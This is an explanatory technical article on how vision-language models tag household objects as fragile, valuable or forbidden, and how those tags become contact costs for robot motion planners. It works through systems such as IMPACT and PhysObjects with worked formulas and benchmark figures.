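# Tagging objects as fragile, valuable or forbidden with vision-language models to set robot safety costs

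## What an object tag is and how it becomes a contact cost

An object tag is a label or score attached to one object in a robot's surroundings, such as "fragile" or "contact cost 8 of 10". A robot that works in clutter needs such tags to tell objects it may brush against from those it must avoid. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can supply tags even for objects that nobody described to the robot beforehand. Software then turns each tag into a contact cost, the penalty that a planner or learning algorithm assigns to touching that object.

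Suppose a robot arm has to reach a spice jar on a kitchen counter. A wine glass, a toy bear and a phone are in the way, and a stove knob sticks out beside the jar. The jar is the target object, which the task requires the robot to touch. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version of this scene, with only the jar, the bear and the glass, to show what goes wrong when a robot treats all collisions alike.

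Conventional motion planning forbids every collision, which can leave no path through dense clutter. In *CaSCo*, Kumar, Liu and Sung (2026) ran a collision-free planner on 40 simulated scenes, half of them shelves and half tabletops, and it solved none. Even when a collision-free path exists, it may be a long detour over the clutter. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) similarly object that blanket no-go zones shrink the space a robot can work in and make the robot less efficient.

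The planner could instead permit contact and add one unit of cost for each object the arm hits. A path that topples the glass then has the same cost as one that pushes the bear aside, and if a second soft toy stands behind the bear, the planner goes through the glass. Ling and colleagues point out more generally that scoring robot motions with an equal penalty per object ranks one solid collision above several gentle ones, although people may well find the gentle ones more acceptable. The robot therefore needs a separate cost for each object.

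### From camera image to cost map

The usual pipeline starts with a colour image and a depth reading for each pixel, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface shown there. One camera cannot see behind a tall object, so Ling and colleagues assume at least two cameras.

A detector then finds the objects. Older detectors recognise a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary detector takes free text, such as "wine glass" or "stove knob", and returns a box around each match. Liu et al. (2023) reported that *Grounding DINO*, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, reached an average precision of 52.5 (out of 100) on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, without training on any COCO images.

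A box outlines an object only roughly. The box around a wine glass includes the space on either side of the stem, and in clutter that space may well show the bear. A segmentation model therefore narrows the box down to a mask, the set of image pixels assigned to one object. SAM 2, the segmentation model that Ling and colleagues use, needs a spatial prompt such as a point or a box, so a detector has to run first. Its successor, SAM 3, combines detection and segmentation, going straight from a text phrase to masks. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this change as a move from spatial interaction to semantic reasoning. SAM 3 can take a simple phrase such as "phone", but *SAM 3* (2025), by Meta's SAM team, lists complex text queries and referring expressions as unsupported, which rules out "the phone that is lying closest to the stove".

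The next step is to query the VLM. Ling and colleagues number the objects on the image, send it to GPT-4o with the list of objects and some general principles about contact, and receive a score from 0 to 10 for each object. Kumar and colleagues have the model choose one of five levels, from negligible to critical, and assign a fixed weight to each level themselves, which makes the planner less sensitive to arbitrary numbers from the model. They prompt the model to consider the consequence of disturbing the object, so an empty plastic cup and a cup of hot liquid can receive different levels, although a detector would label both "cup".

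At this stage the scores belong to pixels, while the arm moves in metres. The depth readings make the conversion possible. If a pixel lies u columns to the right of the image centre and shows a surface at depth d, and the camera has a focal length of f pixels, then the surface lies to the right of the camera's axis by

x = u × d / f

For example, if u = 100, d = 0.9 metres and f = 600, the horizontal offset is 0.15 metres. The vertical offset is calculated the same way, and a further transformation converts the point from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes all of this as a single matrix equation. It projects the contents of a detector box without a mask, so it then cleans up the result by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeping only the largest remaining cluster.

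After projecting every object in this way, the software can fill in a cost map, a grid over the workspace that stores the contact cost at each position. Such grids are slightly older than automatic scoring. In *VoxPoser* (2023), language models compose "affordance maps" of where the gripper should go and "avoidance maps" of where it should not. Ling and colleagues point out that VoxPoser's user has to say what to avoid, whereas in their own system the VLM works this out from the image.

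A robot can also do without the grid. In *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a small car-like robot that sorts its laser scanner's points into touchable and untouchable sets. Their VLM is too slow to run on every scan, so it runs only after the robot has travelled a certain distance or a certain time has passed. In between, the software shifts the stored masks to follow the robot's movement. Anything outside a "movable" mask counts as untouchable, so an object that the detector misses usually causes only a detour. However, a clean-up step adds points that lie very close to a touchable cluster to that cluster, so a vase standing right against an empty box could be tagged as touchable. If a push fails, the robot relabels the points as untouchable, backs off and plans again.

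A robot system can use the resulting costs in planning, filtering or training. In planning, a search algorithm looks for the lowest-cost path before the arm moves, as in the systems of Ling and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues. In filtering, a safety filter corrects commands during the motion, changing each proposed action as little as possible so that a constraint still holds. Hu and colleagues apply one to the output of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. In training, the policy incurs the costs while it learns. For example, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises task reward while keeping expected cost under a set limit.

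### The cost of one step

In its simplest form the cost at time step t is a sum of weights:

c(t) = Σ w(o), over every object o that the robot touches at step t, except the target object

Here w(o) is the contact cost of object o. The sum of c(t) over all the steps of an episode is the cumulative cost.

A per-step sum makes the cost of a contact depend on how long it lasts. An arm that leans on the bear for 20 steps incurs the bear's cost 20 times, while an arm that shatters the glass in a single step incurs the glass's cost once. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by counting each object's cost once per path, however often the robot disturbs it. That rule suits sudden breakage better than it suits a paper cup in a slowly closing gap. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) simulate mechanical damage that accumulates at every step while the load on an object exceeds a threshold,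 and stays at zero below it. Under their model, an arm could lean lightly on the bear indefinitely without damaging it. The per-step sum and the once-per-path rule both simplify this, but a planner can compute them without knowing the forces.

A contact cost can cover only the objects the robot touches, or also those that move as a result. The difference matters because a harmless push on the bear may send it into the glass. Kumar and colleagues simulate each push and add the weight of every object that moves to the cost, and their comparisons suggest that this matters at least as much as the weights do. They tested a planner that assumes a static scene, first with a weight of 1 for everything and then with object-specific weights. They replayed the paths in simulation and added up the weights of all the objects that moved. With object-specific weights, the median total fell only from 26.0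 to 24.0 on the shelves, and rose from 25.0 to 42.0 on the tabletops. The medians cover only the scenes each planner solved, and the weighted planner solved more of the tabletops (70% against 55%), so harder scenes may explain part of the rise. Still, good tags helped little when the planner ignored where the objects would go. The version that simulated the pushes and counted the knock-on collisions solved every scene, with medians of 18.5 on the shelves and 25.0 on the tabletops.

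The target object is exempt because the task cannot succeed without touching it. If the spice jar carried a contact cost, every successful path would incur it, and a learner could lower its cost by never reaching the jar. A filter that treated the jar as an obstacle would steer the gripper away at the last moment. Hu and colleagues describe this as a common result of adding a filter naively, and one that harms task performance. Ling and colleagues give the target a cost of −1, which draws the planner towards it. The exemption allows contact but does not stop the gripper from crushing the jar. That requires a limit on force, which w(o) does not provide.

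### Fragile, valuable and forbidden

"Fragile" and "valuable" both argue for a high weight, but for different reasons. A fragile object is likely to be damaged by contact, whatever it is worth. A valuable object is costly or painful to lose, whether or not it breaks easily. The two fit together if the weight is an expected loss:

w(o) = chance that contact damages o × loss if it does

Fragility raises the first factor, and value raises the second. For robots that have broken down, Nguyen and colleagues similarly define impact as the probability of a harmful interaction times its severity. The following numbers for the kitchen scene are invented.

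| Object | Chance of damage | Loss | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bear | 0.01 | $15 | w = 0.15 |
| Wine glass | 0.3 | $40 | w = 12 |
| Phone | 0.05 | $800 | w = 40 |
| Stove knob | – | – | hard limit |
| Spice jar (target) | – | – | exempt |

The glass is six times as likely to break as the phone, but hitting the phone costs more than three times as much. A robot with only a "fragile" tag would protect the glass and push the phone. Price alone is also misleading. A $300 cast-iron pot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage gets a weight of 0.30, far below the weight of the $40 glass.

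A single score from a VLM merges the chance of damage with the size of the loss. An 8 for the wine glass could mean either a high chance of breakage or a large loss. The difference is useful to the robot because moving slowly lowers the chance of damage but not the loss. A camera also helps more in judging fragility than value. In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) define fragility as how easily an object can break or be damaged, and note that people can see from appearance alone that a glass cup is more fragile than a plastic bottle. But an heirloom vase and a cheap copy may look identical in a photograph, and the paper's list of ten physical concepts includes mass and material but not value.

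Even the chance of damage varies with how the robot touches the object. In the simulator of Balaji and colleagues, damage depends on the force of the contact, though brittle objects have lower damage thresholds and lose condition faster above them. The 0.3 for the glass is therefore for some typical touch, perhaps a slow brush with the forearm, and would be much higher at full speed.

The stove knob is sturdy and cheap, so it is neither fragile nor valuable, but a bump may still turn on the gas. It is tagged as forbidden, which means the robot may not touch it at all. An object can be forbidden because it is hazardous or because someone has said so. A high contact cost would not guarantee that the robot avoids the knob, because a planner will accept any finite cost when the alternative costs more. If hitting the knob costs 50 and the only other route hits both the glass and the phone, at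 a cost of 12 + 40 = 52, the planner takes the route through the knob.

A hard constraint removes the route from the search. Kumar and colleagues assign a contact cost even to their "critical" level and use hard constraints for objects that the robot must never disturb. Li and colleagues require a minimum distance between the robot and every untouchable point, and drop the requirement for touchable ones. If enough forbidden objects surround the jar, no path remains and the robot has to give up or ask for help, as with collision-free planning in clutter. This is a reason to reserve the forbidden tag for things like the knob and give the glass and the phone a contact cost instead.

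A hard limit is difficult to express in training. Constrained reinforcement learning normally caps the average cost. Tayal and Nambi (2026) object in *ShieldVLA* that such a cap holds only in expectation and allows occasional critical violations. In an invented example, if touching the knob has a cost of 10 and the cap is 1 per episode, a policy that turns on the gas in one episode out of ten stays within the limit.

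## PhysObjects: teaching a model fragility and mass from human comparisons

To set a contact cost by expected loss, a robot needs an estimate of how easily contact damages each object. In 2023, Gao and colleagues tried to teach a VLM to make that estimate from photographs. They started with InstructBLIP, an open-source VLM, and found that it judged physical properties poorly. They suspected its training data was the cause, because internet images and text contain few examples of people reasoning about how heavy or breakable an object is. They collected such examples in a dataset called PhysObjects and trained InstructBLIP further on it, a step called fine-tuning. The resulting model, PG-InstructBLIP (for "physically grounded"), can score photographed objects for fragility, mass and other properties.

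### Collecting the comparisons

The photographs come from EgoObjects, a Meta dataset of frames from first-person videos filmed in household settings. It contains 117,424 images of 4,203 individual objects in 277 categories, with a box around each object. Gao and colleagues chose eight main concepts to train on. Mass, fragility, deformability, material and transparency apply to every object. The other three apply only to containers: what is inside, whether the container can carry liquid, and whether it is sealed. They held back density and liquid capacity to test whether training on the main concepts would help with related ones.

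A person can label an object's material with a word, such as "glass". Fragility is harder to label from a photograph because it has no obvious unit. Two people who agree that a wine glass is fragile may still rate it 6 and 9 out of 10. Comparisons avoid this problem. For fragility, mass and deformability, each worker saw two objects side by side and chose left, right, equal or unclear. The instructions defined the more fragile object as the one workers would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it. The fragility labels may therefore partly reflect value, since people also take care with sturdy objects that are expensive to replace.

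The team recruited 573 workers on the platform Prolific and had three of them judge each example, which produced 39,600 annotations for 13,200 examples. One question in ten had a known answer, and the team discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right. One pair in five showed two objects of the same category, such as two mugs, so that a model could not rely on category names alone.

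At least two of the three workers agreed on 93.7% of the examples, and all three agreed on 58.1%. For fragility the figures were 93.6% and 53.1%. The majority figures are less impressive than they look, because three people choosing at random among four buttons would reach a majority 62.5% of the time. They would all agree only about 6% of the time, so the workers clearly shared a notion of fragility, although they were not unanimous on nearly half of the fragility pairs.

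Software added another 417,000 labels without human annotators. For each comparison concept, Gao and colleagues put some object categories in a high tier and others in a low tier, so that every object in the high tier has more of the property than any object in the low tier. For fragility, the high tier contains water glasses and televisions, and the low tier contains keys, dumbbells, screwdrivers and kitchen knives. The software then labelled every pair that had one object from each tier.

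Automatic labelling adds little about fragility. Only about 2,600 of the automatic labels concern fragility, against roughly 317,000 for deformability, because few categories fit a fragility tier. The fragility pairs are also easy, since InstructBLIP ordered 95% of the automatic ones in the test set correctly before fine-tuning. When the team trained a version without automatic labels, its accuracy on the human-labelled fragility pairs stayed at 94.6%. The model's improvement on fragility therefore seems to come mostly from about 2,100 pairs that people compared.

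### From a yes-or-no answer to a score

A VLM produces text, while a comparison needs a number for each object. Gao and colleagues obtain one by showing the model a crop of a single object and asking "Is this object fragile?" The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the score is the ratio of two of them:

s = p(yes) / p(no)

The score is 1 when the model assigns both answers the same probability, and the score has no upper limit. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the model can also answer "unknown".

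To learn from comparisons, the team needed a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person picks one object over the other. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A is more fragile than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the model gives a water glass a 0.9 probability of "yes" and 0.1 of "no", so its score is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. For a door key, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the score is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The predicted probability that a person calls the glass more fragile than the key is 9 / (9 + 0.67), or about 0.93.

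Training compares this prediction with the worker's choice. Let y be 1 if the worker chose A, 0 if the worker chose B, and 0.5 if the worker chose "equal". The loss for one comparison is

L = −[ y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P) ]

If the worker chose the glass, the loss is −log 0.93, or about 0.07. If the worker chose the key, the loss is −log 0.07, or about 2.7, and training strongly pushes the key's score up and the glass's score down. If the worker answered "equal", the loss is lowest at P = 0.5, when the two scores are equal.

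The same probability can be written with logarithms. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by s(A) gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(log s(A) − log s(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between two log scores, and the loss is the standard one for yes-or-no classification, so the team could use ordinary methods to train on the comparisons. They updated only the module that connects InstructBLIP's image encoder to its language model.

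After training, the robot can query the model about each object once and sort the objects by score, so 20 objects take 20 queries instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

### Accuracy on a few dozen pairs

Gao and colleagues tested the model on objects it had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of human-labelled pairs that each model ordered correctly, where guessing would score 50%. For the "names only" column, a text-only language model received the correct category names and 128 solved examples. The last column is an inference from the published percentages.

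| Concept | Names only | InstructBLIP | PG-InstructBLIP | PG-InstructBLIP, reworded question | Likely number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility | 64.9 | 78.4 | 94.6 | 83.8 | 37 |
| Mass | 73.3 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 45 |
| Deformability | 62.8 | 67.4 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 43 |

The fine-tuned model judged fragility much better than both InstructBLIP before fine-tuning and a text model given only the objects' names, which suggests that it used the objects' appearance. Mass was harder to judge, and before fine-tuning, InstructBLIP did worse with pictures than the text model did with names.

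The tests are very small. The appendix lists 57 human-labelled test pairs for fragility, 56 for mass and 65 for deformability, and the team then removed pairs without a two-thirds majority and pairs that workers found equal or unclear. They do not print the remaining counts, but nearly all the percentages fit 37, 45 and 43 pairs. For example, 35 out of 37 is 94.6%, and 36 out of 45 is 80.0%. (One fragility result, 91.2% for a model trained on that concept alone, does not fit 37, so the count remains a good guess.)

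If the count is right, the gain on fragility from 78.4% to 94.6% amounts to six pairs. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 82% to 99% for PG-InstructBLIP and from 63% to 89% for InstructBLIP. The model probably improved, but it is unclear by how much. The drop to 83.8% with the question "Is this object easily breakable?" amounts to four pairs. Several variants of the training recipe scored between 94.6% and 100%, a difference of only two pairs, which is too small to tell which recipe is best.

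Larger tests support the general claim that fine-tuning helped. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 84.6% on material (374 test examples before filtering) and from 54.2% to 70.3% on density (500 pairs before filtering), although the model never trained on density.

The filtering also made the fragility test easier than real use. It removed about 20 of the 57 pairs, including pairs on which people disagreed, and a robot in a kitchen still has to score those objects. Removing pairs of equally fragile objects matters less, because misordering them does little harm.

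### From scores to robot plans

The team next tested whether a better VLM leads to better plans. An open-vocabulary detector lists the objects in a photograph, and GPT-4 receives the list along with an instruction such as "Bring me the heaviest object." GPT-4 queries the VLM about individual objects and gets the three most likely answers with their probabilities. When it has enough information, it either writes a plan or reports that the task is impossible.

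A person outside the team judged the plans for 51 tasks in eight scenes. With PG-InstructBLIP, 88.2% of the plans were correct, compared with 56.9% with InstructBLIP and 33.3% when GPT-4 planned without a VLM. The difference was largest for tasks that combine several properties, such as finding a metal container that can hold water. Accuracy on these tasks rose from 27.8% to 94.4%.

In trials with a real robot arm, plans based on PG-InstructBLIP succeeded in 9 of 10 tasks, compared with 4 of 10 for plans based on InstructBLIP. The team repeated the robot's movements until they worked, so these figures measure only the plans. Wording affected the model's answers here too. PG-InstructBLIP gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when asked whether a clear glass jar was translucent, although "transparent" had been a separate option in its training question.

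These results provide little evidence about fragility in particular. Only two of the 51 planning tasks and one of the ten robot tasks involve identifying the most fragile object, and in all three, fragility determines which object the robot picks up. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a fragility score helps a robot decide how to move past an object, which is what a contact cost is for.

### What a ranking leaves out

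The comparisons can teach a model that a glass is more fragile than a key, but not how much force breaks the glass. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not grounded in physical quantities and that a robot could not use them to tell whether an object is too heavy to lift.

The limit follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the glass from 9 to 90 and the key from 0.67 to 6.7, but the probability is still 0.93. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall scale of the scores, so no particular score marks where an object becomes too fragile to touch.

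The ratio between two scores reflects how reliably people would choose one object over the other, not how much the objects differ physically. If everyone can see that one frying pan is slightly larger than another and calls it heavier, training will push their mass scores far apart, even if the pans weigh 1.0 and 0.9 kilograms. The scores for an anvil and a feather might end up with a similar ratio.

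A planner needs the probability of damage, not just a fragility ranking, once a path touches more than one object. Suppose one route brushes a wine glass, another brushes three toy bears, and damage to any of these objects would cost the same. If the chance of damage is 30% for the glass and 1% for each bear, the planner should go past the bears, at an expected 0.03 damaged objects instead of 0.3. If the glass is thick and toughened and its chance of damage is only 2%, the planner should go past the glass. The glass ranks above the bears in both cases.

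A designer can still use a ranking to flag the most fragile items for extra caution, or to choose between two routes that each touch one object, provided the losses are equal. To add up costs, however, someone has to assign numbers to the ranks, as Kumar and colleagues do for their five levels.

### Later benchmarks

*PhysBench*, which Chow, Mao and colleagues published in 2025, covers more physics than PhysObjects, but models still mainly choose between options. Its 10,002 test questions combine text with images or video and cover the properties of objects, the relationships between them, the scene around them, and events such as collisions. The properties include mass, density, friction, stiffness and elasticity, but not fragility. The best model in the original evaluation, OpenAI's o1, answered 55% of the questions correctly.

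To learn why models failed, experts sorted the mistakes three VLMs made on 500 questions into six causes. Most mistakes came from misperceiving the image or lacking physical knowledge. Larger models and more training data did not consistently improve performance. The team found few relevant physical terms in the training data of three open models, which agrees with the explanation Gao and colleagues gave two years earlier. Fine-tuning on examples from the benchmark helped, including on five robot manipulation tasks.

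Scores have since risen. Wizwand's *Physical Perception on PhysBench* page, which collects published results, lists 64.4 for GPT-5, 56.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52.1 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are second-hand. The models were released in 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

Misperception also limits newer models. *TriPhysBench* (2026) gives models physics questions about videos and lets them search the web and run Python code. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.50 overall. In the two parts of the benchmark with separate scores for each step, it scored 0.90 and 0.93 for formulas but 0.49 and 0.59 for observation. It generally chose the right equation but had more trouble getting the right quantities from the video. A robot that tags objects from camera images also depends on accurate observation.

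*OmniFysics* (2026) introduces FysicsEval, a benchmark that tests numerical prediction of physical attributes as well as physical understanding. Wizwand's *Physical Perception on FysicsEval* lists GPT-5 at 40.3 for prediction and 89.9 for understanding, Qwen3-VL-8B at 20.1 and 90.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 19.8 and 89.4. The two scores may not share a scale, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Comparing the models on each score is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash score about the same as GPT-5 on understanding but only about half as high on prediction. Good answers to questions about physics are therefore weak evidence that a model can supply usable numbers.

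Some models now routinely produce such numbers. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2*, a later model in the same line, can return the mass, density and stiffness of a laptop or mug in a photograph. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes these values as estimates informed by prior knowledge, not measurements. A planner that receives "0.35 kg" cannot distinguish an estimate from a measurement unless the software also passes on some measure of uncertainty.

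### Datasets with measured masses

Checking the accuracy of mass estimates requires objects of known mass. *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) introduced VisPhysQuant, a dataset of about 300 videos of small household items with depth readings, filmed by moving a phone around each object. The team weighed most objects on a digital scale accurate to 0.3 grams and used manufacturers' figures for those they could not weigh. The masses range from about 1 gram to 5 kilograms, with a median of 80 grams. The median was 12.7 kilograms in an older dataset of product models used in earlier studies, because most of the products were furniture.

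Yokomizo and colleagues scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated mass by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.778. At a ratio of 0.778, a model would estimate an 80-gram object at about 62 or 103 grams, which is close enough to tell a paper cup from a full bottle. They used the estimates to set a robot's initial grip force. In their demonstration, an older method based on 3D reconstruction misjudged the mass, and the robot gripped too weakly to lift the object.

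Adding visual aids to the image brought modest gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 0.806 when the image included a box around the object, and to 0.789 when it showed the object's measured width and height. But these measurements can mislead the model, because the phone's depth sensor uses laser pulses, which can pass through glass, so it overestimates the distance to transparent objects. If the distance is 20% too long, the measured width is 20% too large, and if height and depth grow in proportion, the volume is 73% too large. The wine glass is therefore among the hardest objects to measure, although it is the one a robot most needs to judge correctly.

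Food offers a larger test because researchers have weighed thousands of meals. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (Lian, 2026) distinguishes ranking portions by size from estimating their weight in grams. Lian fine-tuned an image model on 2,253 weighed cafeteria dishes. Its average error was 24.8 grams on similar dishes but 467.5 grams on meal trays from another dataset, worse than the 373.3 grams from guessing the same weight every time. The model could still rank portions of a food it had never seen, but counting the food's pixels worked equally well.

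General VLMs, which had no training on these datasets, were less accurate on the cafeteria dishes but did better elsewhere. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average error of 60.3 grams on the dishes and 248.5 grams on the trays. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had average errors of 56.5 and 225.6 grams. Both beat a constant guess on all four datasets that Lian used, but an error of more than 200 grams is large for trays with a median weight of 456 grams.

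Lian found that a single labelled photograph of the same food cut the fine-tuned model's error on one of the outside datasets to 28.3 grams. A household robot might similarly weigh a few of the objects it handles often and use those weights to correct its other estimates. Nobody has shown that this works for kitchen clutter, and Lian's correction factor differed from food to food, so weighing a mug might not improve the estimate for a vase.

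People are not very accurate at this task either. *PhysVGGT* (2026) reports a median human score of 0.675 for judging the mass of household objects from images, using the same ratio as Yokomizo and colleagues. Its model, which predicts mass from one image, scored within 0.022 of that. The human score suggests that comparisons by human workers cannot provide precise masses, however many a team collects. It does not show that Gemini outperforms people, because the objects differ from those in VisPhysQuant.

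*PhysVGGT* also turns its estimates into a force. For a gripper with two fingers, the smallest force that keeps an object from slipping is

F = m × g / (2 × μ)

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between finger and object. A 0.2-kilogram glass with a friction of 0.4 needs about 2.5 newtons from each finger. This is a lower limit, and safe handling also requires an upper limit, the force at which the glass cracks. Mass and friction do not determine that limit. A thin wine glass and a steel cup can weigh the same and be equally slippery.

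VisPhysQuant and the food datasets record mass but not breaking force, which is much harder to collect because measuring it destroys the object. Simulation avoids destroying real objects, as in the damage model of Balaji and colleagues, but someone still has to choose the thresholds. A VLM can draw on human judgements and general knowledge to tag a real glass as fragile, but these benchmarks give no measured threshold for checking the tag.

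## IMPACT: scoring every object from 0 to 10 for how well it tolerates contact

A planner can use a VLM's judgement of an object without knowing how much force would break it. Ling and colleagues took this approach in IMPACT, a University of Southern California system first posted in March 2025 and since revised. GPT-4o gives each object a whole-number score from 0 to 10, where 10 means the least tolerance for contact. The planner then looks for a path to the target object that pushes only low-scoring objects, and only in directions where a push should do little harm.

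### LAPP: a person names what the robot may hit

*Language-Conditioned Path Planning* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, LAPP, in which the user tags objects by stating in words which ones the robot may hit, for example plush toys. LAPP changes only the collision checker in an ordinary planner. A standard checker takes a position of the arm and returns 1 if the arm would hit something and 0 otherwise. The LAPP checker is a neural network that takes a single camera image, the arm's joint angles and the user's phrase. It estimates the probability that the arm would hit anything except the named objects, and the planner treats a value above 0.5 as a collision.

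Xie and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 simulated scenes of two to five objects each, with correct answers supplied by the simulator, and tested it on about 2,000 arm positions. It was right 82.9% of the time when the phrase named no object and 78.9% when it named one. Accuracy fell to 63.9% when they replaced the object's name with a synonym, such as "hat" for "cap", and to 54.7% for object classes missing from the training data.

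These errors add up along a path because LAPP plans in ten steps. If each check were right 78.9% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right on about 9% of paths. The true figure is probably higher, because neighbouring arm positions look alike and so their errors probably cluster. In small planning tests, LAPP reached the target in 8 of 10 attempts when the user named one permitted object, and in 7 of 10 when the user named none.

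LAPP also does not predict how an object moves after the arm hits it. Xie and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a struck object may slide or fall into others and make the rest of the path unsafe. IMPACT replaces the user's phrase with scores from GPT-4o, and its current version adds a rough prediction of where each push would send an object.

### What GPT-4o takes into account

Ling and colleagues publish their full prompt, in which they ask GPT-4o to rate the risk of damage in a collision based on each object's material, stability, surroundings and potential to set off a chain reaction. They illustrate the last two factors with a ball that could roll into a wine glass and a sturdy sugar box next to one, both of which should score higher than they would alone. The prompt does not mention price or sentimental worth, so a high score mostly reflects fragility and surroundings, and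 an expensive phone in a tough case could score low.

In an example from the first version of the system, a coffee cup scored 8 and a toy bear scored 3. In another scene, a toy bear scored 4. The team intended scores to depend on an object's surroundings, which may explain the one-point difference, but it may also be noise. The software itself sets the target object to −1 and the tabletop to 10.

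One point makes little difference for the bear, but it can decide whether the robot may push an object at all, because the planner allows pushes only on objects that score 5 or below. A score of 6 therefore rules out pushing as strictly as the forbidden tag on the stove knob, even though the object may only be breakable. If GPT-4o gives a 6 to a plastic jug that deserves a 5, the robot can't take any route that pushes the jug. The opposite mistake lets the robot push a fragile object.

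### A cost that depends on the direction of the push

With a single score per object, every push on that object is rated the same, although pushing a bottle into a wine glass is worse than pushing it into empty space. Ling and colleagues calculate a second number for each point where the gripper could touch an object. They flatten the three-dimensional cost map into a grid seen from above, in which M is the object's score at each position. At each contact point, the software samples pushes of different distances, angled up to 25 degrees to either side of straight into the surface. It then checks what the object would run into and scores the outcome.

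| What the pushed object hits | Outcome score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 |
| A low-cost object | 0.600 |
| A high-cost object | 0.100 |
| The target object | 0.025 |

Hitting the target scores lowest, below even hitting a wine glass, presumably because a push that moves the target can ruin the task. Ling and colleagues describe a real trial of the first version in which the arm knocked over a glass bottle, which fell against the target tomato and sent it rolling away. The outcome score thus reflects both damage and task success.

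The sampled pushes do not count equally. Each has a likelihood

l = exp(−[(δ / 33)² + (θ / 25)²])

where δ is the distance, which ranges from 20 to 50, and θ is the angle in degrees. The shortest push, straight into the surface, gets a likelihood of 0.69, while the longest push at the widest angle gets 0.04. The software combines the outcome scores and likelihoods into a safety score f_s for the contact point. A value near 1 means that a push there should be harmless.

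The next formula blends this safety score with the score from GPT-4o:

M′ = a × M + (1 − a) × (10 − 10 × f_s)

The second term turns f_s into a danger rating on the same scale of 0 to 10, and a sets the balance between the two. M′ makes up the directional cost map, in which the cost of touching an object depends on the side from which the gripper pushes it. The cost of one push is then

push cost = 8 + 10 × M′

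For an object with M = 3 and an illustrative value of a = 0.5, the cost of a push depends on its direction. If the gripper pushes the object towards open space and f_s = 0.9, then M′ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the cost is 28. If the gripper pushes it towards something fragile and f_s = 0.2, then M′ = 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, and the cost is 63.

With the same value of a, each extra point from GPT-4o adds 5 to the cost of a push. Going from a perfectly safe direction (f_s = 1) to one that always sends the object into a high-cost neighbour (f_s = 0.1) adds 45. For objects that the robot may push, small errors in the VLM's score therefore matter less than errors in predicting where the objects will go. The exception is the step from 5 to 6, which also matters when the object is a neighbour, because a push into a high-cost object scores 0.1 instead of 0.6.

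The planner uses A* search, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial path. At each step the gripper can move, rotate or push. Moving costs 1 per unit of distance and rotating costs 1.8, so a push at 28 is worthwhile only when a detour would cost more. In one of the team's examples, the planner rotates the gripper and pushes a stack of books at a total cost of 23.5, because the detour would cost 50. In the companion example, pushing a stack of bowls has infinite cost.

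Some gripper positions are forbidden, including any that intersect a high-cost object or cover a cell where M′ exceeds a set maximum. A low-scoring object can therefore be off limits from one side but not from another. Other positions incur a penalty that grows as the gripper gets closer to high-cost objects.

### A plastic bottle beside a glass one

Whether a robot can safely bump an object depends partly on the object's position. In *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe*, Bovitz (2026) quotes Karan Owalekar, one of the two lead researchers, on the example of an empty plastic bottle. A robot can safely bump the bottle when it stands alone, but Owalekar considers it "equally risky" when it stands next to a glass bottle, because the robot may knock it into the glass.

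IMPACT can account for the glass in two ways, which have different effects. GPT-4o may raise the plastic bottle's score because the glass is nearby, as the prompt instructs, and the sampled pushes may lower f_s in the direction of the glass. The following costs again use a = 0.5, with f_s = 0.9 for a push away from the glass and 0.2 for a push towards it.

| GPT-4o's score for the plastic bottle | Push away from the glass | Push towards the glass |
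|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 63 |
| 5 | 38 | 73 |
| 6 | not allowed | not allowed |

If GPT-4o scores the bottle as a piece of plastic, the directional map correctly distinguishes pushing it toward the glass from pushing it away. If GPT-4o follows the prompt and raises the score to 6, the robot may not push the bottle in any direction, even away from the glass. A score that actually made the two bottles "equally risky" would have the same result. The prompt and the sampling both count the same danger, and the higher score from the prompt can cancel the benefit of the sampling.

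The instruction may still be worth keeping. The prompt also covers a fragile object on top of a stack of books, which a check for sideways collisions could easily miss, and a ball may roll farther than the longest sampled push. It might be better to ask the VLM only about stacking and rolling, and to use the geometric check for neighbouring objects. The team's experiments do not test this, because they remove all of GPT-4o's scores at once rather than only the part that comes from an object's surroundings.

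### Results in simulation

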